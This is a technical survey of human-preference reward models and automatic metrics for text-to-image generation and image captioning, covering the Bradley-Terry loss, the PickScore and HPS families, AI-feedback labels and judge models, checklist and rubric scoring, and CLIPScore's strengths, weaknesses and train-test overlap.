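People's choices say which image is better but not what score either should get. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives each candidate a positive strength and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

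P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximizing a product of probabilities is the same as minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms, so the loss for one pair is

loss = −log P(preferred candidate wins)

In an illustration by Xu and colleagues, two pictures of an ocean have scores of 0.6 and −1.4. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that people prefer the first picture with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13, if the annotator preferred the first picture, and 2.13 if the annotator preferred the second. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever picture the annotator preferred.

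Training on each pair pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong outcome. In the example, that probability is 0.12 if the model was right and 0.88 if it was wrong, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

The gap between two images' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. A slight flaw that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a dramatic difference in style that divides people. If everyone in the data prefers A, widening the gap always lowers the loss, which is one way for a network to overfit.

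**Scores have no fixed zero point.** Suppose we add 5 to the score of every image for one prompt. The ocean pictures now score 5.6 and 3.6, but the difference is still 2, so the probability and the loss stay the same. This holds for every pair, because annotators only compare images made from the same prompt. The data therefore determine the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their overall level.

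Averages over prompts are still meaningful if every generator gets the same prompts. Here are two generators and two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Prompt 2 with 5 added | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Generator B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

A leads by 0.4 in both cases. But if we had tested A only on prompt 2 and B only on prompt 1, A would have lost by 0.3 before the change and won by 4.7 after it. An average score from one set of prompts therefore can't be compared with an average from another set, and a rule such as "keep all images above 0.5" may be strict for some prompts and lax for others. In practice the levels aren't random, since the same network scores all the prompts, but training doesn't check them against human choices.

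Training algorithms can get around the problem. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates several images for each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, which cancels any constant shared by the group's scores.

**Text reward models** are built and trained the same way. People compare or rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers take a language model, replace its next-word output with a single number, and train it with the same loss. The method came to images from text: *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes its loss as analogous to the one used for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human feedback. Text rewards also have no zero point, so a reward of 3 for an answer about cooking and a reward of 1 for an answer about law don't show that the first answer is better.

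### ImageReward's successors

Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the choices of people who used their web app to make pictures. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) went back to paid annotators in *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2) but broadened the range of images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) followed it with *HPSv3*, and *HPSv3++* (2026) trains HPSv3 further on images from a newer generator.

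| Score | Comparisons | Who chose | Starting network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Annotators trained on written rules | BLIP | One number |
| PickScore | 583,747 | 4,375 volunteer users | CLIP-H | Scaled similarity of text and image vectors |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | 57 paid contractors | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Scaled similarity of text and image vectors |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Qwen2-VL-7B | A mean and a spread |
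| HPSv3++ | About 212,000 new ones | Annotators judging text-following and aesthetics separately | Qwen3-VL-8B | One number that depends on the generator's capability and training stage |

HPSv2's training set and Pick-a-Pic differ less in how much information they contain than in their number of comparisons. For HPSv2's training set, one annotator ranked each group of four images, and 107,515 such rankings make 645,090 pairs. (The remaining 153,000 comparisons are in the test set.) Six pairs from one ranking contain much less information than six separate choices by different people. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues recorded each choice separately, but many choices concern the same few prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic use prompts that occur more than 50 times. PickScore's training compensates by giving examples with frequent prompts less weight.

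**Ties.** The Pick-a-Pic app shows two images, and the user picks one or declares a tie. PickScore's loss treats a tie as a 50% preference for each image. A tie adds 0.43 to the loss if the images' scores differ by 2, and this amount falls to zero as the scores approach each other. Apart from its handling of ties and its weighting of examples, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss.

**Images and prompts.** Most earlier training images came from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and its variants. HPSv2's dataset includes real photographs and images from nine generators. ChatGPT rewrote its DiffusionDB prompts because many consisted largely of style words. Of the original prompts, 28.5% contained "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used images from 16 generators and added 57,759 high-quality photographs to give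 the model examples of excellent pictures.

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's design, and training changes only the vectors it produces. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight GPUs. They also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the preferred image had to outscore the images for other prompts in the batch as well as the rejected image. This lowered accuracy on held-out choices from 70.5% to 65.2%, further evidence that matching images to prompts and predicting preferences are different tasks.

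HPSv2 multiplies the cosine by 100, and its scores for different generators are close together. In the animation category, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 27.26 and version 2.0 averages 27.48. If the scaling factor learned in training stayed near 100, a gap of 0.22 between two images would correspond to a predicted probability of only 55% that a person prefers the higher-scoring one.

HPSv3 replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model that processes the image and the prompt together. The change of model accounts for most of its improvement. On HPSv3's own test set, Ma and colleagues report 63.5% accuracy with CLIP, 66.3% with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version.

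HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the resulting score distributions. If two images have means of 0.6 and −1.4, each with a spread of 1, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is about 82%, compared with 88% without the spread. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is 1.7 instead of 2.13, so a wrong label affects training less. Compared with the ordinary loss, this raised accuracy on the same test set only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%, but the gain on Pick-a-Pic was larger, from 70.6% to 72.8%.

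Ma and colleagues had already removed much of the disagreement by training only on pairs where the annotators strongly agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves few divided votes from which the model could learn that a preference is weak.

### HPSv3++

All the scores so far were trained on images from older generators, and many of the training pairs contrast an image from a good generator with one from a bad generator. But a generator in training produces several similar images for each prompt, and the score has to distinguish between them. For HPSv3++, annotators therefore compared images that a single recent generator, Qwen-Image, had made from the same prompt. They judged separately how well the images followed the prompt and how good they looked.

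Training had two stages. In the first, the model trained on the new pairs, and the program removed any part of an update that would have made the model worse on HPSv3's old pairs. In the second, the model received as extra inputs an estimate of the generator's capability, inferred from the image, and a measure of how far the generator's training had progressed. It also trained on images without human labels, using a loss that rewards wider gaps between the scores of images for the same prompt.

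The reported accuracies, compared with HPSv3's, are:

| Test set | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3's own test set | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8% | 76.3% |
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 66.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| New pairs, aesthetics | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| New pairs, text-following | 73.3% | 88.1% |

Accuracy improves a lot on newer images and falls slightly on the two older datasets. On HPSv3's test set, accuracy was 76.5% after the first stage, so nearly all of the gain came from the second. Recognizing which image came from the stronger generator could help on that test set, but it can't explain the gain on the new pairs, which all come from one generator.

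The results on the new pairs are probably somewhat inflated. After annotation, HPSv3 and a judge model also compared each pair, and the makers discarded those where both contradicted the human. This removed about a third of the labels, and the test pairs come from the remainder. Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected something that people see and models miss.

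### Whose preferences, and what one number loses

Paid annotators judge images for other people's prompts by written criteria, whereas Pick-a-Pic's volunteers write their own prompts, often with more in mind than the words express, and choose the image that comes closer to what they wanted. Kirstain and colleagues see this as the main advantage of their data. Wu and colleagues object that anonymous users make it hard to control quality or look for bias. They can describe their own 57 paid contractors, but the group is narrow, since 50 were under about 35 and none had special training in art.

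The label "expert" is an unreliable guide to who the annotators were. Xu and colleagues call their annotators experts, but Kirstain and colleagues call the same people crowd workers. Wu and colleagues list their contractors as "Expert" in a table but describe them in the text as average annotators.

A single score also averages over people who want different things. If half of them prefer a photograph and half a watercolor, the best fit gives both images the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. Majority preferences can also be circular. If three people rank three images A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score per image can reproduce all three majorities. One response is to fit a separate score to each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded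 choices, and tests each score on 50 of that user's choices.

A single score also combines different qualities of an image. Ban and colleagues argue that preference scores mix beauty with faithfulness to the prompt. They had a judge model check images from 11 generators against about 30 yes/no questions per prompt. Recraft-v4, ranked 29th in public voting, came fourth of the 11, and hunyuan-image-3.0, ranked 15th, came tenth. The prompts were deliberately long and complicated, so faithfulness can matter more here than in most requests. Still, someone who needs a poster with the right text on it can't tell from a preference score whether an image scored well because of the text or the lighting. HPSv3++ doesn't solve this, because although its annotators judged the two qualities separately, the model still outputs one number.

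## Scores learned from or given by other models

Collecting the comparisons for ImageReward took two months of paid annotation. A general language or vision-language model can replace the annotators. Developers use such models to label preference pairs for training a reward model, to score candidates directly, and to answer yes/no questions about each candidate.

### Preference labels from a model

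AI feedback means labels that come from a model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) credits its first use to *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. People still compared responses for helpfulness, but a language model chose the more harmless of two responses in a multiple-choice question.

Lee and colleagues replaced all the human labels with labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. They prompted it to explain which of two responses was better and then to answer "1" or "2". They recorded the probabilities of the two answers, repeated the prompt with the responses in the opposite order, and averaged each response's two probabilities. If response A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. The Bradley-Terry loss can use this label directly, as if 65% of people had preferred A.

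They then trained text generators on the resulting reward models and asked people to judge the output:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy, human labels | Reward model's accuracy, model labels | People's verdict on the trained generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Even (50%) |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | 52% for model labels, not a significant difference |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% harmless with model labels, 76% with human labels |

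The reward models trained on model labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the generators trained on them were about as good or better. Part of this accuracy gap is expected because the human labels came from the same source as the test choices. Combining both kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

Image reward models still rely mainly on human labels. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) merged existing datasets into about 236,000 samples to train UnifiedReward, which scores or compares images, videos and text about them. The paper attributes half of all samples (about 118,000) to human annotators, and 89% of the image-generation samples (about 61,000 of 69,000). *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used about 70,000 pairs of generated images,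 76% of them with human labels. For the other 24%, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favored one image and supplied the matching label, and three other models checked the result.

A reward model can also label preference data for training an image generator. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generate several images (for example, eight), and UnifiedReward picks a winner in each of four pairs. It then scores all eight images, and the highest-scoring winner and lowest-scoring loser form a new preference pair for training the generator. No person reviews these pairs, although the labels derive partly from earlier human choices.

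### Prompting a judge for a score

A judge model can give the reward itself, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to rate a response from 1 to 10, but instead of taking the rating it would print, they used the probability of every possible rating:

score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 6 with probability 0.1, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.4. The expected rating is 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its expected rating is 6.9. The most likely rating is 7 in both cases, so printed ratings would probably not show the difference.

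Scoring images one at a time can produce many ties. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B score images this way. It ranked 26.5% of pairs correctly, or 58.0% if a tie counts as half right, which means it gave both images the same score in 63% of pairs.

VQAScore uses a single yes/no question to measure how well an image matches its prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give a vision-language model the image and ask whether it shows what the prompt describes. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes". The method needs no human ratings of generated images because the model has already learned to answer questions about pictures.

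Lin and colleagues designed VQAScore to register how the words of a prompt fit together. CLIP can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". Winoground tests for this with examples that each have two images and two captions, which use the same words in a different order. A metric passes an example only if it scores both correct matches higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the time, and people pass 85.5%. CLIPScore passes 7.8%. Training on human preferences doesn't reliably help, since ImageReward passes 12.8%, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%. Lin and colleagues report that VQAScore does two to five times as well as such baselines.

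They also trained their own model for the purpose. In many vision-language models, the image comes before the question, so the question can't affect how the network processes the image. Their model lets the image and the question influence how each other is processed.

Like CLIPScore, VQAScore measures only how well an image matches its prompt. Its single probability for a long prompt doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the image.

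### Checklists with dependencies

A program can check what an image is missing by splitting the prompt into questions. An early example, *TIFA* (2023), used one model to write multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, and scored the image by the share of questions a second model answered correctly from it.

Arena-T2I Hard, the benchmark of long prompts by Ban and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions to check each image and records which questions depend on others. Gemini 3 Pro writes the questions once per prompt, and a judge model answers them for each image. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. This rule keeps an image from getting credit for details of a missing object, which can happen when each question is scored independently.

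One of their examples is the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Suppose a generator draws a red dog on a blue chair, and the judge is careless enough to accept the dog's color and position as the cat's:

| Question | Depends on | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | No | No |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | No (skipped) | Yes |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | Yes | Yes |
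| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | No (skipped) | Yes |
| **Score** | | **2/5 = 0.4** | **4/5 = 0.8** |

The rule also gives main objects more weight. A missing cat lowers the score by three points here, and a cat of the wrong color lowers it by one. Ban and colleagues trained two generators that differed only in this rule, and the one trained without it won 45.8% of comparisons by a judge model.

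The drawback is that one wrong answer can make the program skip related questions. In a test with a picture of the god Vishnu under a peepal tree, Gemini 3 Flash answered that there was a peepal tree when asked each question separately, but that there wasn't when given the whole list at once. After the second answer, the program skipped the questions about the tree's leaves, its bark and the sunlight through it, although the model had answered yes to two of these when asked separately.

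Splitting a prompt into separate questions can also lose its meaning. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an earlier method produced the question "is the someone happy?" from a prompt with one happy person on the phone and another sitting angrily. *DEPICT* (2026) combines answers to separate questions with VQAScore's single question about the whole prompt.

### Learning the rules from preferences

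The questions in Arena-T2I Hard have equal weight, apart from the effect of dependencies, and are chosen without using human preferences. Kao and colleagues instead look for one set of rules that applies to every prompt, and use human choices to weight each rule.

They start with 256 preference pairs, either from HPSv3's training data or from Pick-a-Pic. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred the winning image in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules, for example that images should be sharp and detailed. A judge model then gives the probability p that an image satisfies each rule, and the image's reward is a weighted sum:

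reward = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + …

These rewards predict human choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. Say two rules have weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Image A satisfies them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, and image B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. A's reward is higher by 1.5 · 0.4 − 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.4, so the model predicts that people choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or 60%.

Only the weights need fitting, which makes this a logistic regression. It is sparse because the program adds a penalty to the loss:

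penalty = λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

A rule keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty on that weight, so rules that repeat others tend to get a weight of zero. The program keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights and finds pairs that they rank wrongly. Gemini identifies what the rules missed and proposes new ones, and the program fits the weights again. This process runs for ten rounds, and the final set is the one with the best accuracy on separate validation pairs.

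On MMRB2, a test set with 1,000 expert-labeled pairs of generated images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62.5% with rules learned from HPSv3's data. Without rules, it scored 59.4% when it compared the two images directly, the same as HPSv3. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger judge, gained less from rules, going from 70.8% to 71.4% at best. On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 scored 74.0%, well above the 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B with rules.

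The regression accounts for only part of the improvement. An earlier method that weights all its rules equally scored 59.1% on MMRB2 with the same judge. Sparse selection with positive weights raised the score to 60.1%, and the remaining 2.4 points came from repeated refinement on difficult pairs and a better choice of starting pairs.

Kao and colleagues also used the rules as a reward for training an image generator. Thirty graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the image from the generator trained with the rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The reported margin of error, about ±4 percentage points, treats all 600 choices as independent, but there were only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

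### The case for model labels

Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Kao and colleagues needed only 256 human-labeled pairs and two to four hours on four GPUs. But when their method runs, the judge checks each image against up to 20 rules, which they estimate takes about 21 times as much computation as a reward model built on a vision-language model and about 3,400 times as much as one built on CLIP.

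**Consistency.** *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a judge model write criteria before it compares images. With these criteria, the accuracy of three judge models had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.4 points over three runs. In Ban and colleagues' tests, asking questions separately and asking them all at once gave the same answer 93.8% of the time, though a biased judge can be just as consistent.

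**Interpretability.** A checklist shows where an image failed. The best generator on Arena-T2I Hard missed about 17 of 74 requirements in one portrait, including the exact text of a tattoo. Learned rules also show the preferences behind a reward. One rule from HPSv3's data, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy when the image looks much better. A rule against omitting requested objects to make a scene more appealing has a weight of 0.02. Someone who needs accurate pictures can see this imbalance and change the weights.

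### The case against

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. Any systematic difference between these probabilities can affect the reward.

Models used as judges often favor a position, and reward models trained on their labels can inherit this bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging over both orders cancels a pure preference for one position, but the resulting label is near 0.5 and carries little information about quality. A reward model trained on the smallest model's labels predicted 66.4% of human choices, and one trained on the largest model's labels predicted 74.2%, though the smallest model is also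 weaker in other ways.

Using a larger model may not reduce order bias when judging images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that judges' preferences differed by 30.2 to 34.6 points between the original and reversed orders, with little difference between small and large models. When the judges wrote criteria without human examples, the gap was still 27.8 to 31.6 points. Criteria based on human choices reduced it to about 10 points and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

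Some judges are also too lenient. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.0% correctly, but about 70% of the correct answers were yes, so accuracy alone can overstate how well a judge detects violations. Qwen3-VL-32B recognized 99% of the requirements that were met but only 49% of those that were violated, so as a training reward it would often give credit for mistakes.

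**Favoring related models.** There is little evidence on whether models that score images favor those from related generators. Gemini models wrote and answered the questions for the Arena-T2I Hard leaderboard, and a Gemini image generator came first. Ban and colleagues tested the question writer's influence by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write new questions. On the 243 prompts compared, Gemini's generator led Grok's by 0.866 to 0.850 with the original questions, but the two were virtually tied with the new ones, at 0.802 and 0.803. The two OpenAI generators' scores fell slightly more than average, so GPT-5.4's questions don't seem to have favored them. But Gemini 3 Flash answered both sets of questions, so any bias it has toward Gemini's images would have remained.

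**Shared errors.** Three judges that each get 20% of pairs wrong are all wrong together on only 0.8% of pairs if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they make the same mistakes. Their agreement looks equally convincing in both cases. Ban and colleagues trained a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on a combination of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and a later version of UnifiedReward. A judge model chose its images over those of the untrained generator in only 38.2% of comparisons. With a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, the result was about even. They conclude that all four scores are biased toward attractive images and that combining them amplified this bias. The scores were learned largely from human choices, so the result is only indirect evidence about judge models. It suggests caution about labels like those in Omni-Reward, where other models check GPT-4o's work and would confirm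 any mistake they share with it.

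## Correlation with human ratings of image captions

Researchers have used both kinds of score on the same image captions and compared the results with the same human ratings. In 2021, CLIPScore, which needs no references, matched those ratings more closely than reference-based metrics did. But later tests showed that CLIPScore misses many small errors, and that most of the reported agreement with human ratings comes from spotting captions that are obviously wrong.

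### The rated captions

Most published comparisons use these four collections:

| Collection | Captions | Who judged them | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | 5,664, for 1,000 photographs | Three "expert" raters per caption | Score from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors) |
| Flickr8k-CF | 47,830, for the same photographs | At least three crowd workers per caption | Does it describe the image, yes or no? |
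| Composite | About 12,000, for 3,995 photographs | Crowd workers, one rating per caption | Score from 1 (no relevance) to 5 (relates perfectly) |
| Pascal-50S | 4,000 pairs, for 1,000 photographs | 48 judgments per pair | Which of the two is closer to a reference caption? |

*Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) treated captioning as a search problem, in which a program picks the best caption for a photograph from an existing pool. Many captions in the two Flickr8k sets were therefore written for a different photograph. The lowest possible score makes up 58% of the ratings in Flickr8k-Expert, and 88% of the captions have the lowest score in Flickr8k-CF, where a caption's score is its share of yes answers.

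The Composite dataset comes from the 2015 paper *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning*. Workers rated each caption for relevance and thoroughness (how much of the image it covers), but metric papers such as *DISCODE* (2025) use the relevance ratings.

### CLIPScore's results in 2021

Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with the standard metrics on all four collections. The first three columns give Kendall's tau times 100, and the last gives pairwise accuracy. The reference-based metrics used four or five references per image.

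| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | Pascal-50S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (runs of up to four words) | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 72.6% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 | 79.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 78.7% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 80.7% |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 83.1% |

CLIPScore beat CIDEr and SPICE on all four collections. Unlike them, it uses the image and needs no references. Access to the image probably explains much of CLIPScore's lead, because ViLBERTScore-F, an earlier metric that uses both the image and the references, had come close to CLIPScore, with 50.1 on Flickr8k-Expert and 52.4 on Composite. References still contain useful information, since RefCLIPScore did better than CLIPScore on all four collections.

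Small choices in how the correlation is calculated can matter as much as the choice of metric. The Flickr8k-Expert figures follow the usual convention of treating the three ratings of each caption as separate items. Averaging the ratings first raises SPICE from 44.9 to 52.9, above the 51.2 that CLIPScore gets without averaging. In Composite, one of the rated captions for each image is also one of the references. Hessel and colleagues removed it from the references before scoring. When they left it in, SPICE rose from 40 to 53 and single-word BLEU from 31 to 49, because the metrics were comparing some captions with themselves.

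The Pascal-50S averages combine easy and hard comparisons. When one of the two captions describes a different photograph, CIDEr scores the correct caption higher in 98.1% of pairs and CLIPScore in 99.3%. When people wrote both captions and both are correct, CIDEr matches the raters' preference in 65.1% of pairs and CLIPScore in 56.5%.

However, these raters were comparing captions with a reference, as CIDEr does. Hessel and colleagues report results for a second set of 11 judgments per pair, which they had first used by mistake. In that set, CLIPScore leads on pairs of correct human captions, by 60.3% to 53.7%. Caption length alone predicts 65.4% of these judgments, compared with 51.7% in the standard set. This fits Vedantam and colleagues' observation that people often favor the longer sentence when they choose directly between two captions. The two sets of judgments seem to measure different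 preferences, and a different metric does better on each.

CLIP was trained on web images, so its training data might have included the test photographs. To check, Hessel and colleagues collected 250 of their own photographs that had never been online and generated two captions for each. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that at least two of three raters preferred. Always picking the shorter caption would have matched the raters' preference 72% of the time, and agreement among the raters was 93%.

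### News captions and other special cases

CLIPScore did much worse on captions for *New York Times* photographs. For each of 106 images, 20 annotators chose which of two machine-written captions was closer to the published one. METEOR, an older metric that aligns the words of a candidate with those of a reference, matched 93% of human choices, while BLEU matched 91% and CLIPScore matched 65%.

The gap arises partly because annotators were asked to judge how close each caption was to a reference. But news captions also contain facts that no one could get from the picture. About 95% of the captions name a person, place or organization. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while annotators preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. According to the published caption, the home was a stop on a tour by that group.

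Scoring captions against bad references can work worse than using no references. Hessel and colleagues tested metrics on 2,800 ratings of alt text, the descriptions that Twitter users add to images for people who can't see them. The images had no proper references, so the researchers used the text of the tweet instead. The best purely reference-based metric had a tau of 15, below the 25 for length alone, while CLIPScore, which doesn't need references, reached 48.4.

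Neither kind of score could predict which of two playful or emotional captions people found more engaging. CLIPScore matched 57% of those choices, no more than caption length did, and BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE matched 51% to 53%.

### Captions with deliberate errors

A set of human ratings covers only the mistakes that appear in its captions. To test a metric on a particular kind of mistake, researchers introduce that mistake into a correct caption and check whether the score falls.

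*FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) describes a set of captions with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The makers generated several false versions of each caption and kept the one that a captioning model found hardest to reject. Hessel and colleagues took one true and one false caption for each of 32,000 images, and counted how often each metric gave the true one the higher score:

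| Metric | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0% | 92.6% |

CIDEr does worse than CLIPScore with one reference caption but better with four. If an image shows a bicycle and the only reference doesn't mention it, word matching can't favor a caption that says "bicycle" over one that says "motorcycle". With four references, at least one is more likely to mention the bicycle.

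This test has since become too easy for the best metrics. Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*, report 96.7% accuracy without references for Pearl, a metric they trained on human ratings. FLEUR, a judge model, gets 96.8% without references and 98.4% with four. *Rigel* (2026) reports that its judge model, fine-tuned on human ratings, is more accurate than the metrics it was compared with, using either one reference or four.

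CLIP easily detects a wrong noun in a caption, because the noun usually names something that isn't in the picture. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) built harder examples from questions about images that an image model had answered wrongly. They used a language model to turn each question into two captions, one with the wrong answer and one with the right answer. If the picture shows yellow pants and a red car, the false caption might describe the pants as red. It differs from the true caption by a word or two, and the wrong word still fits something in the image.

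The test had 38,383 such pairs. CLIPScore failed to rank the true caption higher in 46.3% of them, barely better than guessing. Two other reference-free metrics had similar failure rates: 46.0% for UMIC, which uses a network trained to tell real captions from altered ones, and 46.8% for PAC-S, a version of CLIPScore with further training on generated images and captions. In a sample of 2,000 pairs, the majority vote of five human workers was wrong 15.4% of the time.

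Ahmadi and Agrawal then changed one thing at a time:

- **Nonsense words.** They replaced the right answer with an object from the picture. For a photograph with a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 on their rescaled CLIPScore, and the correct "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405. On average over 23,841 images and questions, nonsense captions of this kind scored higher than correct ones, by 0.526 to 0.501.
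- **Negation.** CLIPScore ranked a caption below its negated version in 41.4% of cases.
- **Word order.** It failed to rank a caption above a shuffled copy in 34.3% of cases. UMIC failed in only 9.2%.
- **Number of objects.** Its average rose from 0.449 for captions that named one object in the picture to 0.561 for captions that named three.

CLIPScore therefore works much like a check on whether the things a caption mentions are in the image, and what the caption says about them has little effect on the score.

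Workers marked 255 of 2,000 generated captions as incorrect, and 10 of 100 supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right when checked. These mistakes add some noise to the results, but people faced the same noise and made a third as many errors. Ahmadi and Agrawal tested no reference-based metrics, so their results don't show whether references would have helped, though an ordinary reference caption would often omit the color of the grass.

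### Metrics trained on caption ratings

Three newer collections have many more ratings. Polaris has about 131,000 ratings from 550 annotators, Nebula has average ratings from 805 annotators for about 33,000 captions, and Spica has about 333,000 ratings from 2,360 annotators. All three use a five-point scale. Spica's annotators judged each caption's fluency, relevance and descriptiveness in relation to the image and any references.

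Each team trained a metric on its own collection: Polos on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula and Pearl on Spica. For Pearl, Hirano and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the ratings from the outputs of four existing image and text networks, which they left unchanged. Pearl scores a caption against the image. If references are available, it also scores the caption against each one and averages the highest of those scores with the image-based score.

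The same Pearl model can score captions with or without references, so it gives a clean estimate of what references add. References raised its tau from 56.6 to 58.6 on Flickr8k-Expert, from 58.4 to 60.4 on Composite and from 53.0 to 55.4 on Nebula. Four people who rated 330 of the Nebula captions without references still did better than Pearl, with an average tau of 63.0 against the existing human ratings.

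### Test captions in the training data

Zhang and colleagues checked these three collections for test captions that also occur in training sets. Because file names differ between the collections, they compared image pixels and caption text.

Within a single collection they found almost no overlap, but the collections share a lot with each other:

| Training set | Share of Polaris test set | Share of Spica test set | Share of Nebula test set |
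|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0% | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| Nebula | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica | 68.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

For 96.7% of the captions that Spica's training set shares with the Polaris test set, the average human rating is also identical. A metric trained on Spica has therefore already been trained on the human ratings for most of the Polaris test set. These percentages count ratings, because Polaris and Spica store each rating as a separate item. The overlap is 32% instead of 68.4% when counted by caption, because the shared captions are the ones that many people rated.

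Flickr8k shares nothing with any of the training sets, and Composite shares at most one caption. The papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel also tested their own metrics on sets with almost no overlap, so those results remain valid. Overlap becomes a problem when a paper tests a metric on a collection related to the metric's training set. For example, the DENEB, Pearl and Rigel papers all report Polos as a baseline on Nebula, although Polos was trained on about a quarter of that test set.

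To test whether having the answers in the training data raised the metrics' scores, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl and DENEB, three times on the original data and three times without the duplicated test examples. Pearl's tau on the Polaris test set was 61.3 with the duplicates and 57.6 without them.

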